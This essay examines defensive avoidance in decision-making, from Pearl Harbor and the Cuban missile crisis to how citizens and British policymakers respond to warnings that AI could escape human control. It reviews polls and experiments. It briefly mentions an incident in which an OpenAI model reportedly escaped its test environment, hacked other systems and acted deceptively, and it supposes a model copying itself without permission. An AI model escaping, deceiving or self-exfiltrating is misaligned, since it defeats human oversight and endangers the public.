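Using separate experts kept the researchers from adjusting the outcome ratings to fit the procedures. It could not prevent knowledge of the outcomes from biasing accounts of the procedures, because everyone who wrote about the crises knew how they had ended. Historians look for unread memos after a disaster but may not notice them after a success.

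Difficult crises may also both disrupt deliberation and end badly, in which case poor procedure would reflect the difficulty rather than cause the outcome. Schafer and Crichlow found some evidence against this in a study of 31 cases that hardly overlap in time with the earlier 19, with outcomes rated by 21 foreign policy experts. Worse information processing again went with worse outcomes for both national interests and international conflict, while the situation mattered very little. They later extended the research to 39 cases under nine administrations in *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, and again concluded that the decision-making process affects results.

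#### The dispute over the Cuban missile crisis

In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, Welch (1989) challenged the 1987 study by re-examining its best-documented case, the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and Kennedy met with his advisers over almost two weeks before the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw them. Janis had long treated these meetings as a model of vigilance. Welch argued that new evidence showed the study's sources were incomplete, and he questioned its conclusions and its criteria for good deliberation.

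Many early accounts of the Cuban missile crisis came from people with an interest in President Kennedy's reputation. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* describes how the first of them portrayed Kennedy and his brother Robert making the Soviets back down. They left out that Robert Kennedy had privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey, an important concession that most of the president's advisers did not know about. A researcher who used only those accounts would have overestimated how much the full group of advisers contributed to the settlement.

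Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, and defended their favourable view of the deliberations. The new evidence does not settle the matter, because Kennedy may have searched carefully for options, considered the trade thoroughly, and kept the concession secret for political reasons.

Changing the score of one of the 19 crises would probably not remove the correlation. But if the researchers misjudged the crisis with the best records, they could have made larger mistakes about the others. Schafer and Crichlow found something similar in different crises, which makes the result more convincing.

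These studies support the advice to deliberate carefully, but they provide little evidence of defensive avoidance, because a president who panicked could show the same seven symptoms as one who avoided the subject.

### Other explanations for ignored warnings

A historian who claims that leaders avoided a warning must first show that the warning was clear at the time. Baruch Fischhoff showed why this is difficult in a 1975 experiment in which people read the same description of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Those who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a probability of about 34 percent on average, while those who learned that the British had won put it at about 57 percent. Japanese carriers had gone silent before while in home waters, but a historian of Pearl Harbor knows where the missing carriers were this time, and so can easily overestimate how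 alarming their silence should have been.

Some of the clearest warnings also arrived too late or never reached Kimmel, so he could not have avoided them. *Pearl Harbor*, Vice Admiral Homer Wallin's history of the attack, includes a message from Honolulu to Tokyo, dated 5 December, that lists the warships in port. American codebreakers intercepted it but did not translate it until 10 December. Washington had earlier decoded instructions for Japanese agents to report the exact positions of ships at Pearl Harbor, but never told Kimmel.

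Vidyalankar (1980), in *Pearl Harbor: Why Surprise?*, compares several explanations for the failure to expect the attack. One is that officials had the relevant information but discounted it because of mistaken beliefs, and defensive avoidance is an explanation of this kind. Others are slow routines, rivalry between departments and Japanese deception. Vidyalankar favours deception, combined with American inattention to what Japan's forces could do. On this account, officials could reason well from the information they had and still be wrong, because Japan had planted some of it.

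Even biased reasoning need not be defensive. Renshon and Renshon distinguish motivated bias, in which people have a psychological stake in a conclusion, from errors caused by the limits of human thinking. Northridge's *Pearl Harbor: Estimating Then and Now*, an article for intelligence officers, considers both wishful thinking and national stereotypes. An officer who thought Japanese pilots were incompetent would have dismissed the danger calmly, making the same mistake as one who could not bear to think about it.

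*Rationality at the Brink*, a 1978 article by Jack Snyder, argues that leaders in a crisis want to avoid both war and the humiliation of giving in, and that when the evidence is ambiguous, they suppress this conflict by convincing themselves that one policy serves both aims. Snyder thought Kennedy did this during the Cuban missile crisis. The behavior resembles bolstering, but Snyder explains it by the way the mind simplifies complicated problems, without appealing to fear or lost hope.

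The main explanations would leave different traces in the archives:

| Explanation | Why leaders did not act | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous intelligence | The signs fitted several outcomes | Analysts with no stake in the policy drew the same conclusion at the time |
| Bureaucratic routine | The warning reached them late or not at all | Translation and delivery dates after the decision |
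| Deception | The enemy misled them | Enemy orders to plant false signs, and leaders' reliance on them |
| Calculated gamble | They knew the risk and accepted it | Estimates of the odds and plans in case they lost |
| Defensive avoidance | They feared the danger but saw no better option | Signs of lost hope, followed by refusal of useful information |

#### What the archives would have to show

An ignored warning is weak evidence for avoidance because the other explanations predict it too. The strength of any piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than another:

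new odds of avoidance = old odds × P(evidence | avoidance) / P(evidence | other explanation).

A leader's refusal to be briefed on a danger may be stronger evidence of defensive avoidance than a series of ignored warnings, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that leaders in defensive avoidance would ignore a warning 90 percent of the time, and that leaders who honestly misjudged it would do so 80 percent of the time. An ignored warning then multiplies the odds of avoidance by only about 1.1. If half of the avoiders but only 5 percent of the others would refuse a briefing, a refusal multiplies the odds by ten.

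The most useful document would be a diary entry or letter in which the leader, before dismissing the warnings, admitted that every option looked dangerous and that no better one was likely to appear. Memoirs are much less reliable on this point because their writers know what happened next. Minutes could also show whether a leader demanded more proof of bad news than of good news from the same source. If Nehru's government had questioned the evidence of Chinese restraint in July as severely as it questioned its own generals' warnings, Lebow's explanation would be less convincing.

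Tracking how willing a leader is to discuss a danger over time would help to separate avoidance from a fixed belief. Under the conflict model, a leader who has been avoiding the subject should become more willing to discuss it after learning of a promising new option, even if the evidence about the enemy has not changed. The new option would give no such reason to a leader who simply thinks the enemy is weak. In Kimmel's case, a historian could compare what he said about an air attack before and after Washington turned down his requests for planes.

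Avoidance may also leave few written records, because people do not usually write about a subject they are trying not to think about. A gap in the files is ambiguous, since officials may have discussed the matter by telephone or destroyed the notes. Researchers can learn more from the gap by comparing it with how the same person handled other business that week. An admiral who answered every letter about fuel and training but none about air defence would be a much better example of defensive avoidance than one who was behind with all his correspondence.

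## How the public responds to warnings about AI

Janis and Mann's model covers only people who are torn between accepting and rejecting a course of action. Most people who hear that AI might escape human control have no decision to make comparable to Admiral Kimmel's about what to do with his ships. Suppose a retired bus driver hears the warning on the radio, can't think of anything he could do about it and goes back to his crossword. His inattention is not defensive avoidance, however great the danger, because he isn't torn.

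Janis did not always keep to this limit. His 1986 remark about people who feel hopeless about nuclear war applied to many who had no say over nuclear weapons. They may well have avoided the subject because it frightened them, but that is closer to fear control in Witte's model than to defensive avoidance, which is a way of coping with a hard choice.

The bus driver would be harder to classify if he had once looked for something to do. Perhaps he spent an evening reading about campaign groups, concluded that none of them would make any difference, and now switches off the radio whenever AI comes up. In that case he did face a choice about whether to get involved, and he dropped it after losing hope. Someone who saw him switch off the radio could not tell whether he had given up or had never been interested.

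### Which citizens face a hard choice

Even people who could do something about AI usually have options too easy and safe to cause much conflict. Signing a petition takes a minute and carries no serious risk. According to the flow chart, a woman who thinks doing nothing is dangerous and signing is harmless should sign. Janis and Mann call this unconflicted change. If she doesn't sign, defensive avoidance is an unlikely reason. She may have forgotten, or think that one more name won't make AI any safer.

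In February 2026, around 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in London. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes the march as the largest ever protest exclusively about the risks of AI. Most people had probably never heard of the march, so the low turnout does not show that they were avoiding the subject.

Voters may have more to weigh. A candidate who promises to slow AI development might also delay new medicines or let another country take the lead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, so many may see drawbacks on both sides. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports this conflict among some conservative men in focus groups that summer, who worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China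 do the same. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement, which would avoid both dangers. Janis and Mann would expect them to stay interested as long as they think such an agreement is possible.

Changing career can be a much more painful choice. Suppose a programmer at an AI company reads a colleague's warning that the company has no plan for controlling what it is building. She thinks staying is dangerous because she would be helping to build it. If she left, she would lose the salary that pays her mortgage, and someone less careful might take her place. If she still hopes for a better option, such as a job on the company's safety team, and thinks she has a year or two to look for one, the model predicts vigilance.

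If she finds no such job and stops expecting to, the model predicts defensive avoidance. She might put off the question until her next bonus, tell herself that the danger is the safety team's responsibility, or decide that the warnings are just marketing. Few participants in the experiments on AI warnings are likely to have had as much to lose, so the experiments are a weak test of the model's predictions about severe conflict.

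### Fearful and hopeful messages

In research for a master's degree at the University of Oxford, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. Each article explained that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. The fearful version covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

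The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. Nine percent of its readers gave existential risk the highest rating on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The lowest rating was a third as common among its readers as in the control group. If many readers had protected themselves by dismissing the danger, the lowest rating should have been more common.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Johanna attributes the hopeful article's effect at least partly to readers believing that regulation would work and finding the article more credible. Readers who felt more fear also supported regulation more. The fearful article increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most, while readers who felt more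 hopeful were less likely to support a pause.

The result most relevant to avoidance is that readers of both the fearful and the hopeful article reported stronger intentions than the control group to look for more information about AI risks and to start a conversation about them. The effects were small, but if fear made most people avoid the subject, one would expect the fearful article to weaken these intentions.

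This is early evidence. Johanna tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses and advises readers to interpret the results with caution. The study also used only one article of each kind, so a particular example or argument, rather than the tone, might explain a difference. It measured belief that regulation would work, which is response efficacy, but did not measure hope of a better solution.

Much larger experiments support the finding on perceived risk. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Others saw headlines about present harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. In two of the experiments, the headlines about existential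 threat raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe of that kind by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of what critics had feared, that such warnings would distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In the second experiment, people who had seen the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms somewhat lower, but the third experiment did not repeat the result. The headlines did not seem to put people off thinking about AI's other dangers. Hoes and Gilardi did not compare fearful texts with hopeful ones, so Johanna's finding about belief in regulation still needs a replication.

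#### When optimism reduces action

Johanna's hopeful readers were less supportive of a pause, and a study of AI and jobs found something similar. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician. The optimistic version promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic version predicted worse conditions and fewer jobs, and the balanced version included both. Everyone could then sign one of three petitions or none.

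| Statement | Change in share wanting politicians to intervene | Change in share willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |

The pessimistic statement made people want more intervention without making them less willing to act. People who read the optimistic one resembled the patient who leaves the surgeon's letter in a drawer because he expects a new treatment. If they think AI will turn out well, they have less reason to sign a petition. This does not explain why the balanced statement increased support for intervention but made people less willing to sign. Perhaps its uncertain forecast left them unsure which petition to support.

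Willingness to sign a petition is also a poor guide to behaviour. Almost 43 percent of participants said they would sign one, but only about 3 percent did so on the petition website, or roughly one in fourteen of those who had said they would. The rest can't easily be called procrastinators in Janis and Mann's sense, because the link came at the very end of a long questionnaire and many people were probably tired of it by then.

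Hope may work differently when people connect it with someone's efforts. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) describes two experiments in which messages about agreement among scientists increased support for AI research, partly by making people more hopeful. Hope played a larger part when scientists seemed able to work together effectively. But the messages described AI's benefits, so participants had no threat to avoid.

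### Existential risk compared with other dangers

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction fail partly because people avoid reminders of death. It suggests that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with such a message. The argument draws on terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of death defend their self-esteem and their view of the world, and may play down or reject the reminder in the process. Unlike Janis and Mann's model, this theory does not require people to face a decision or lose hope, so even good evidence for it would not confirm the model.

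In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups.

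A ranking of this kind cannot show that a message puts people off, because the lowest-ranked message may still appeal to most of them. To find out whether warnings of extinction make people less willing to act, the researchers would have needed a group that saw no message.

The results also fit poorly with the idea that people avoid reminders of death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, though they are hardly less morbid. In focus groups about children, participants repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes another study in which the most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed with AI. People engaged with all of these stories even though they involved death, perhaps because they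 could picture who had died.

Trippenbach and colleagues discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion. They argue that it succeeded because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. This explanation is reasonable, but it implies that a terrible danger can hold people's attention when it is familiar. Unfamiliarity would then explain why messages about AI and extinction perform poorly better than fear of death does.

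The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports on a British trial from March 2026 in which the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI. On the group's index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

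Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in this trial. People also acted more readily when a harm was happening now and when it affected others they felt responsible for. People can more easily get angry with a company that is raising their electricity bills than with a machine that does not exist yet. Extinction may therefore have scored low because people had no one to blame, not because they were avoiding the subject.

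### Signs that people are paying attention

In March 2026, about 180 people at Harvard University went to hear Nate Soares, who runs an institute that warns of extinction from AI, argue his case and answer objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would destroy or permanently disempower humanity, if companies continued largely unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. The rise looks large partly because respondents chose from broad ranges. The average rose by only 6 points, and 61 percent did not change their answer.

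Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate of the danger and none lowered it. An hour of frightening argument therefore did not lead these newcomers to play down the danger. But people who avoid the subject would not have attended. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and the results do not show whether some of them found the discussion too upsetting or left for unrelated reasons.

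In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives in a post that had over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A view may mean only that someone scrolled past, but people also discussed the warning widely. According to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic seven months earlier had about a million views, and Jan Leike's on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million.

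People are always reluctant to think about death, so that reluctance cannot explain why one such warning reached a hundred times as many people as another. Lichtenberg points to growing anger about data centres, the large buildings that house AI computers. He also describes the "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so we can infer little from Coxon's huge audience about whether people had considered the argument carefully.

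Polls likewise show widespread concern. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published at the end of September 2026, 73 percent of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. A general fear of death would not produce such a difference, since everyone is mortal.

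*Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, an account by someone who campaigned for candidates favourable to AI safety, also describes voters as much more willing to discuss existential risk than six months earlier. This evidence is anecdotal, and people who open the door to a canvasser may be more willing than most to discuss any subject.

#### Do pessimists give up?

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that people who expect the worst from AI are more interested in controlling it, which suggests that pessimism does not make them withdraw. In its survey of 1,330 adults in early 2026, 83 percent of those who expected AI's effects on the country to be very negative said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 65 percent of all respondents. However, pessimism about AI is not the same as losing hope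 of a better option, and people can complain that a government has done too little without believing that it could succeed.

*UK AI Compass*, a British survey, comes somewhat closer to measuring hope. It found that voters leaving the governing Labour Party were the most worried about AI. Those who had given up on the political system tended to move to Reform, a right-wing party, while those who thought someone could still fix it tended to move to the Greens. Even the disillusioned voters acted by switching parties, although their reasons may have been unrelated to AI. They may also have seen their new party as the better option they had failed to find elsewhere.

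### Disbelief, other priorities and distance

Concern has not led to much organised action on existential risk. Social Change Lab calls this a "mobilization gap" in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. Defensive avoidance could partly explain this, but several other explanations have better evidence.

#### Disbelief

Many people do not think AI will cause a catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated existential risks as less likely than present harms or benefits. In Johanna's study, readers found the fearful article less credible than the others, which limited its effect on perceived risk.

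In July 2026, the company Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of liberals and conservatives, who used dials to record their reactions as they listened. The messages cited warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August, the company replaced those warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and future catastrophes no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

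Janis and Mann would expect this response to bad news from people in unconflicted adherence, whereas people in defensive avoidance would have looked for reasons to dismiss the incident. The comparison is limited evidence because Engagious also changed other parts of the script and did not report the size of the effect. Still, it suggests that many uninterested listeners simply had not believed the earlier warnings.

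#### Other priorities

People who believe the warnings may care more about something else. Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 10,000 people surveyed in five countries in June 2025 ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Someone with one free evening a week may reasonably spend it on one of those problems.

People often campaign about local issues. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts the 300 marchers in London with a petition against a single data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The townspeople had a specific decision to influence and a good chance of winning. Such cases make it hard to separate priorities from perceived efficacy, because people may prioritize the problems they think they can solve.

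#### Distance

People can also accept that a danger exists but still see it as remote. Psychologists call a risk psychologically distant when it seems far from a person's own life in time, place, likelihood or social connection. In Hoes and Gilardi's study, participants rated the impact of existential risks, if they happened, about the same as that of present harms, which may be a sign of this distance. Extinction would be far worse than a biased hiring decision, so many participants may not have pictured it clearly.

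Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, tested a way of making remote dangers feel closer. Some participants spent several minutes writing a story about their own lives with help from an AI system, which used details they had given about themselves. In one experiment, with 1,007 participants, the story was about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 participants, it was about a cyberattack on satellites. For comparison, other participants read an expert-written story on the same subject or used the system to write about something unrelated.

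| Effect of writing the personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The personal story made both dangers feel closer by about the same amount, but it increased policy support much more for satellites. Making a danger feel closer thus sometimes changes what people want done. The experiments did not test AI risk, and people might respond differently to a story about their own family during a loss of control over AI. If they saw no way to prevent it, making it feel closer could give them more reason to avoid thinking about it.

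### What the researchers did not measure

Janis and Mann would claim that people turn away from warnings about AI because they have lost hope of finding a better option. Testing this requires measuring both avoidance and hope, and the main experiments measure each only roughly, if at all.

| Study | Closest measure of avoidance | Closest measure of hope |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna | Intention to read and talk about AI risks | Hopeful feelings, and belief that regulation would work |
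| Hoes and Gilardi | None | None |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | None | None |
| Kestin and Soares | None | None |
| Battiston and colleagues | Reading news about AI, in a later survey | None |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | None | None |

Most of these studies also gave participants little chance to avoid the material. Battiston and colleagues did not let people continue until they had correctly answered questions about the statement they had read. This sensibly ensures that people pay attention, but it stops researchers from observing avoidance, such as closing the page after the first sentence, which the same people could have done at home.

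The experiments therefore count against the claim that warnings of extinction make most people dismiss the danger once they have read about it. They provide much less evidence about who chooses to read such warnings. Researchers could study this by letting people choose between an article on AI risk and one on another subject. They would be most interested in people who consider the danger serious but choose the other article. If Janis and Mann are right, more of these people should choose the article on AI risk after learning that someone may have found a better way to reduce the danger.

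## How policymakers respond to warnings about AI

Most citizens never have to make a high-stakes decision about AI, but a minister might. She may have to answer for it later if she could have restricted AI companies and didn't, or if she restricted them and the warnings proved wrong. The conflict model therefore fits ministers better than it fits most of the public.

### The four questions for a minister

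Suppose a country has many firms that use AI but none that builds the most advanced systems. Its technology minister believes that such systems could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Her officials have drafted a bill that would bar companies from training or selling the most capable models in the country until the companies show that people can control the models.

The policymaker answers "yes" to the first two questions in the flow chart, which are about the risks of not passing the bill and of passing it. Without the bill, the country does nothing about a danger she takes seriously. But AI companies might pull out if it passes, and hospitals and factories would then lose tools that their foreign competitors have. A rival country might also build the dangerous system anyway.

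Some of her colleagues don't feel this conflict. One thinks the warnings are science fiction and sees no serious risk in carrying on as before (unconflicted adherence). Another is sure the companies would never leave such a good market, so he supports the bill without considering alternatives (unconflicted change).

The third question is whether she can realistically hope for something better than these two options. Researchers might find a reliable way to control advanced AI. Alternatively, the leading countries might agree to restrict it, but this would help only if each could verify that the others were complying. Suppose she puts the chance of a technical solution at 20 percent, the chance of an agreement at 30 percent, and the chance that countries could verify it at 50 percent. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one route succeeds is

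1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.32.

She is fairly pessimistic about each step, yet she sees about one chance in three of a better option. Janis and Mann treat "maybe" as "yes", so they would expect her to keep looking. She would lose hope only if she gave up on both routes.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave bad news about technical safety work in November 2026. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports its view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. This might make a minister lose hope if they had already dismissed international agreement as a fantasy, but it would give a minister who still believed in an agreement more reason to pursue it.

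A policymaker's answer to the model's fourth question, whether there is enough time to deliberate, depends on forecasts. Suppose she expects dangerous systems in 36 months. If parliament needs 18 months to pass a bill and a new regulator needs 12 more to start work, she has six months to deliberate. If she expects the danger in 24 months, she is already six months late. A new forecast could therefore change her coping pattern even if she learned nothing new about the bill.

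The model makes these predictions about her:

| Her beliefs | Predicted pattern | What she might do |
|---|---|---|
| A better option may exist, and there is time to find it | Vigilance | Compare the bill with other measures, listen to its critics and plan for companies leaving |
| A better option may exist, but there is too little time | Hypervigilance | Copy another country's law in a week, or ban whatever was in the news |
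| No better option exists, and the danger is years away | Defensive avoidance | Stop reading the briefings and find a way not to decide |

A policymaker who acts quickly has not necessarily panicked. An emergency rule that expires after a year may be a sensible way to gain time, especially if she uses the year to write a better one.

### How avoidance might look in office

A minister who procrastinates might call for more evidence without saying what evidence would settle the matter, or commission a review and then ask another panel to examine its findings. But she could also have a good reason to wait, because AI changes quickly and a law written around today's models may not cover next year's. In that case, she should be able to name a result that would make her act, such as a test in which a model copies itself to an outside computer without permission. She could also have the bill ready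 in case that happens.

A policymaker could pass the decision to the AI companies by accepting their voluntary commitments. The companies know their models best and can change their practices faster than parliament can pass a law, so relying on them is reasonable if someone independent can check what they do. It looks more like buck-passing if she has no way to check and doesn't want one.

Policymakers can also hand the decision over to international talks. In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) note that AI companies are scattered around the world and that their models cross borders easily, which is a good reason to look abroad. They conclude that a domestic bill needs international scope, not that it should wait for a treaty. A minister who waits sensibly would follow the talks closely and decide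 what to do if they failed.

A policymaker who bolsters would exaggerate how well existing safeguards work. She might tell parliament that the country's laws already cover the danger. Some of them probably do apply to AI, such as those on data protection and consumer safety. To find out whether they are enough, she could ask her lawyers whether anyone has the legal power to stop a dangerous system and, if so, under which law. If she avoids asking because she suspects that nobody does, her confidence is a form of defensive avoidance.

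Public statements are particularly poor evidence of bolstering in politics, because ministers have to defend their government's policy even when they argued against it in private. A minister who sounds completely confident in parliament may ask her officials for a better plan the next day.

### What officials say in interviews and surveys

Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people who worked on the governance of AI or biotechnology. They included civil servants in Britain, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, as well as people from companies and campaign groups. The interviews, held in late 2019 and 2020, lasted 30 to 80 minutes.

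Most of the interviewees thought that existing policies were inadequate. One, who had written AI policy, was unsure how governments would respond to an international crisis involving AI. Several expected governments to act only after a disaster. Yet they had not given up. A biotechnology expert who was "definitely not optimistic" about governments still hoped to create new bodies linking scientists with regulators. Pessimism about governments therefore doesn't always lead people to drop the subject, although people who had dropped it were unlikely to be in the sample.

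The interviewees mainly cited incentives and lack of time to explain why governments neglect catastrophic risks. Health agencies struggle to get steady funding for disasters that have not happened yet. One interviewee compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who can think only about the next thing. Nathan and Hyams list no new obstacles at the individual level. This is only slight evidence against avoidance as an explanation, because officials can notice a missing budget more easily than their own reluctance to think about something.

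Three of the findings bear more directly on avoidance:

- One interviewee said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and that officials would find it "too far out". These are different problems. A frightened leader may avoid the subject, while one who finds it far-fetched simply doesn't believe it.
- Several interviewees moved quickly from future threats to things they could achieve by extending existing policies. They may have found the threats unpleasant to discuss, but turning a vague worry into a manageable task is also what good officials do.
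- An official at the European Commission described exercises that encourage senior politicians to take decisions they might otherwise leave to technical experts. The exercises reveal the value judgements behind the experts' approach.

Politicians who delegate a decision to escape a painful choice would probably become keener to escape it when they learn how much is at stake. If they take the decision back instead, they may have delegated it because they honestly thought it was technical, so the last finding may not point to a cure for buck-passing.

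#### Local officials in the United States

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed elected officials of American counties, towns and cities. They received answers from 524 officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

| Share of officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |
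| Expecting it to be positive | 37% | 22% |
| Wanting AI to be regulated | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans wanting regulation | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats wanting regulation | 75% | 84% |

Officials wanted more regulation as they became gloomier about AI. If gloom generally led them to avoid the subject, their support for regulation should have fallen or stayed the same.

But most of these officials were not facing a hard choice themselves. Only 30 percent thought they were likely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 57 percent thought it unlikely. A town councillor can easily say that someone should regulate AI when the work would fall to a state or to Congress. This isn't buck-passing, since a town has no power over OpenAI. The officials were also thinking mostly about other dangers. They most often expected increased surveillance (83 percent), followed by misinformation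 (69 percent).

Fifty-two percent also felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. An official who lacks information may delay for the same reason as the family without a car that has not heard about the evacuation buses. A good briefing could help such an official, but would help less if the official had already read the briefings and lost hope.

Nathan and Hyams describe one case in which informing a legislator's office helped. An interviewee persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress that some catastrophic risks deserved more attention. Together they changed a few words in a directive, and the change committed a significant amount of money to relevant research on ethics. According to the interviewee, the member did not understand the issue or care about it. The member was indifferent rather than defensively avoidant, and the aide could act without changing anyone's hopes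 of finding a better solution.

#### A prediction of deferral

Using Witte's model of fear appeals, the 2026 essay *Fear and Collective Efficacy Under Abstract Risk* predicts "deferral, fragmentation, or rhetorical posturing" if policymakers think AI is very dangerous but have little confidence in regulation or expert agreement. This prediction is close to Janis and Mann's.

Witte's model and the conflict model can make different predictions about a minister, as they do about the smoker with a clinic appointment. If she doubts that her bill would work but thinks an international agreement might be possible, Witte's model predicts fear control, while the conflict model predicts vigilance.

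The essay compares five earlier technologies, though it offers no data on how policymakers behave. American lawmakers regulated railways, electricity and nuclear power without mastering the engineering, but they did much less about internet platforms and complex financial derivatives. The essay attributes the difference to visible harms, a central point at which regulators could apply pressure, and lasting expert bodies.

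This history gives the prediction little support. The prediction is about situations that combine great fear with a lack of any promising remedy, and none of the five cases clearly fits. Nuclear power was frightening, but lawmakers could control it through licensing. They did little about derivatives and internet platforms while the harms were hard to see, which suggests too little alarm rather than too much.

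### Britain's delayed bill

Britain has debated a law on frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose systems) for at least two years. Caputo and colleagues described the government as developing a bill in December 2024. According to Chambers' *UK AI Bill loading… considerations for in-house counsel*, the government postponed a short, focused bill to allow for a broader one, which might have come as early as May 2026. In November 2025, a minister could not confirm to the House of Lords when any bill would appear, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025).

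Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and pressure for a law on AI grew that September. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 members of both houses asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, or AI that surpasses human abilities. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), described existing law as patchy and confused and called for immediate action.

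The government defended its position in a written answer, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, also wrote to a committee chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

On 30 November, Burnham told senior members of parliament that humans must remain in control of AI. The Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026) records him quoting a letter the AI Security Institute had just sent him. The Institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham proposed four international principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and the use of AI for good.

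Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on these principles at the G20 summit in November 2027. Asked about a British AI bill, he indicated that the international principles should come first. The government has set no timetable for the bill.

#### Does the delay look defensive?

This history resembles procrastination in two ways. The bill has no target date, although the compact does, and the reasons for waiting have changed from the need for a broader bill to the need for international principles. A single person who found a new reason to wait each time the last one no longer applied would be suspicious.

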